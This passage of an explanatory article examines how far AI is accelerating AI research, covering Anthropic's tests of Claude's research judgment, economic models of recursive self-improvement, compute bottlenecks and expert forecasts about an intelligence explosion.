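If an AI only carries out other people's ideas, people still limit progress. Anthropic tested Claude's research judgment on 129 moments from real work in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal in 51 percent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20 percent of the time.

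Experiments use most of a company's research computation, so choosing them better could speed up progress even without more chips. Someone also has to decide which problems are worth studying, and this judgment is harder to test because experts disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of research proposals, looking for pairs on which experienced safety researchers agreed. Even so, Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77 percent of the time.

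### How much of this is evolution?

Company data measure the pace of the whole development loop, which has some features of evolution. Teams try many changes, keep those that raise the scores and combine them in the next model. But people and AI models propose changes that there is reason to expect will work, and gradient training produces the weights. If the pace doubled, that would be evidence that AI helps to improve AI, but not that mutation, recombination and selection caused the speedup.

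AlphaEvolve's published savings of around 1 percent are one contribution that can clearly be credited to evolutionary search. To measure the total contribution, a company would have to record which improvements came from evolutionary search and what another method could have found with the same resources. Anthropic's public figures don't separate these improvements from others.

Evolutionary search could also become less important if models get better at predicting which experiments will succeed, because they would need fewer trials. Trial and error works best on problems like speeding up a program, where a trial takes seconds and a computer can score it. Testing a new training method might take days on many chips, so trying thousands of variants is rarely possible.

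### When progress accelerates

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the pace may not keep rising. AI improvements could make research faster, but the remaining improvements could also get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model that includes both effects:

increase in *A* per year = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling *A* halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. *L* is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

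If AI does the research, so that *L* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate (the yearly increase divided by *A*) is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises as *A* grows only if λ is greater than β. The table gives an example of each case, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of *A* | Months needed if λ = 0.5 and β = 1 | Months needed if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
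| Second | 17 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 3 |

In the first case, AI does all the research and keeps improving, but progress slows, so full automation is not enough for an intelligence explosion. In the second case, each doubling takes about 29 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years.

No real system's ability could become infinite in a finite time, because each round of self-improvement takes some time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this could happen only if the time per round quickly approached zero. Suppose each new model takes three months to train, and successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Ability then rises 1,024-fold in a year and keeps accelerating, but never becomes infinite. A fixed mathematical ceiling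 on ability, if there is one, would stop the acceleration.

### Limited computing power

More AI labor is less useful if there aren't enough chips to test its ideas. Suppose research effort is the square root of labor times computing power. With a fixed number of chips, four times as much labor brings only twice as much effort. This has the same effect as halving λ, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the second case above. λ is still above β, so progress accelerates, but each doubling is only 7 percent quicker than the last. The infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years.

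If research needs labor and chips in fixed proportions, extra labor does not help once chips run short, and each doubling then takes 23 percent longer than the last. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labor can replace computing power. One version of their model suggested that it largely could, while another, which accounted for the growing size of the best AI models, suggested that it could not.

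In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the square-root model to work out what a doubled pace of progress implies. She reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computation. If the two had contributed equally, algorithmic progress alone would have to triple for the total to double. Tripling it with the same chips takes nine times as much labor. The easier improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. That is close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report, though both figures are very uncertain.

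Chips can also limit what better algorithms achieve, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which ability equals training computation *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of the algorithms, *A*. If *T* stays at 100 while *A* rises from 10 to 100, ability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 brings no gain until the company has more chips.

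### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Research labor does not grow in exact proportion to *A*, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers. If the product is above 1, AI can accelerate its own progress without more people or chips.

- The return to research effort, which equals λ/β, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
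- Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, by about 6.5 points.
- The third number is how much each extra point increases research effort. Nobody has measured it directly.

The loop sustains itself if one point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain after models had improved by about 16 points, which works out at 9 percent per point. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. The true figure may be lower, since staff probably overestimated their gain.

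But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and recent models may have added more per point. If the gain really rose from fourfold to twelvefold in 2026, the increase would exceed the threshold unless the models had improved by more than seven or eight points. The return to research may also have changed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the return is about 0.7 instead of 1, and the threshold is higher.

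Fast progress therefore does not prove that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the loop by a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Below 1, the effects of each improvement fade from round to round, as with the compiler that speeds up its own code, but progress from other sources can still be fast. According to the paper, the number can also pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. METR's doubled pace is compatible with a number below or above 1.

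Progress may also come in spurts. If training involves two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one, even reducing that step's cost to zero would only halve the total. Further gains would then depend on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely, because AI will probably be more useful for the parts of research that are easy to check.

For the same reason, AI progress may accelerate in algorithms, programming and mathematics without accelerating in other areas. The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, so it could become self-sustaining without producing general reasoning. METR's estimate likewise covers well-specified tasks. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests, so even ordinary programming can require more than those tests measure. However, a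 narrow system might discover a way for models to learn efficiently from little data, which could spread the gains to other abilities.

### What people expect

Cotra and Mowshowitz both say that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment puts full automation of AI research less than a year away, though neither treats this as certain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic thinks the most likely outcome is that AI does most of the work while people continue to choose the directions and judge the results.

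Other companies are investing directly in self-improvement. Sakana AI, which worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and on evolving merged models, has a lab devoted to it, and the start-up Recursive Superintelligence is named after it. These investments show that some researchers believe in the approach, but not that it will work.

The main reasons for doubt are shortages of chips, data and power, and the possibility that automated improvements soon get harder to find. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but the company redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Politics could also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

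Respondents to an earlier survey were much more cautious. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computation, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave an 8 percent chance. Both groups answered more than a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and some respondents might now give higher figures.
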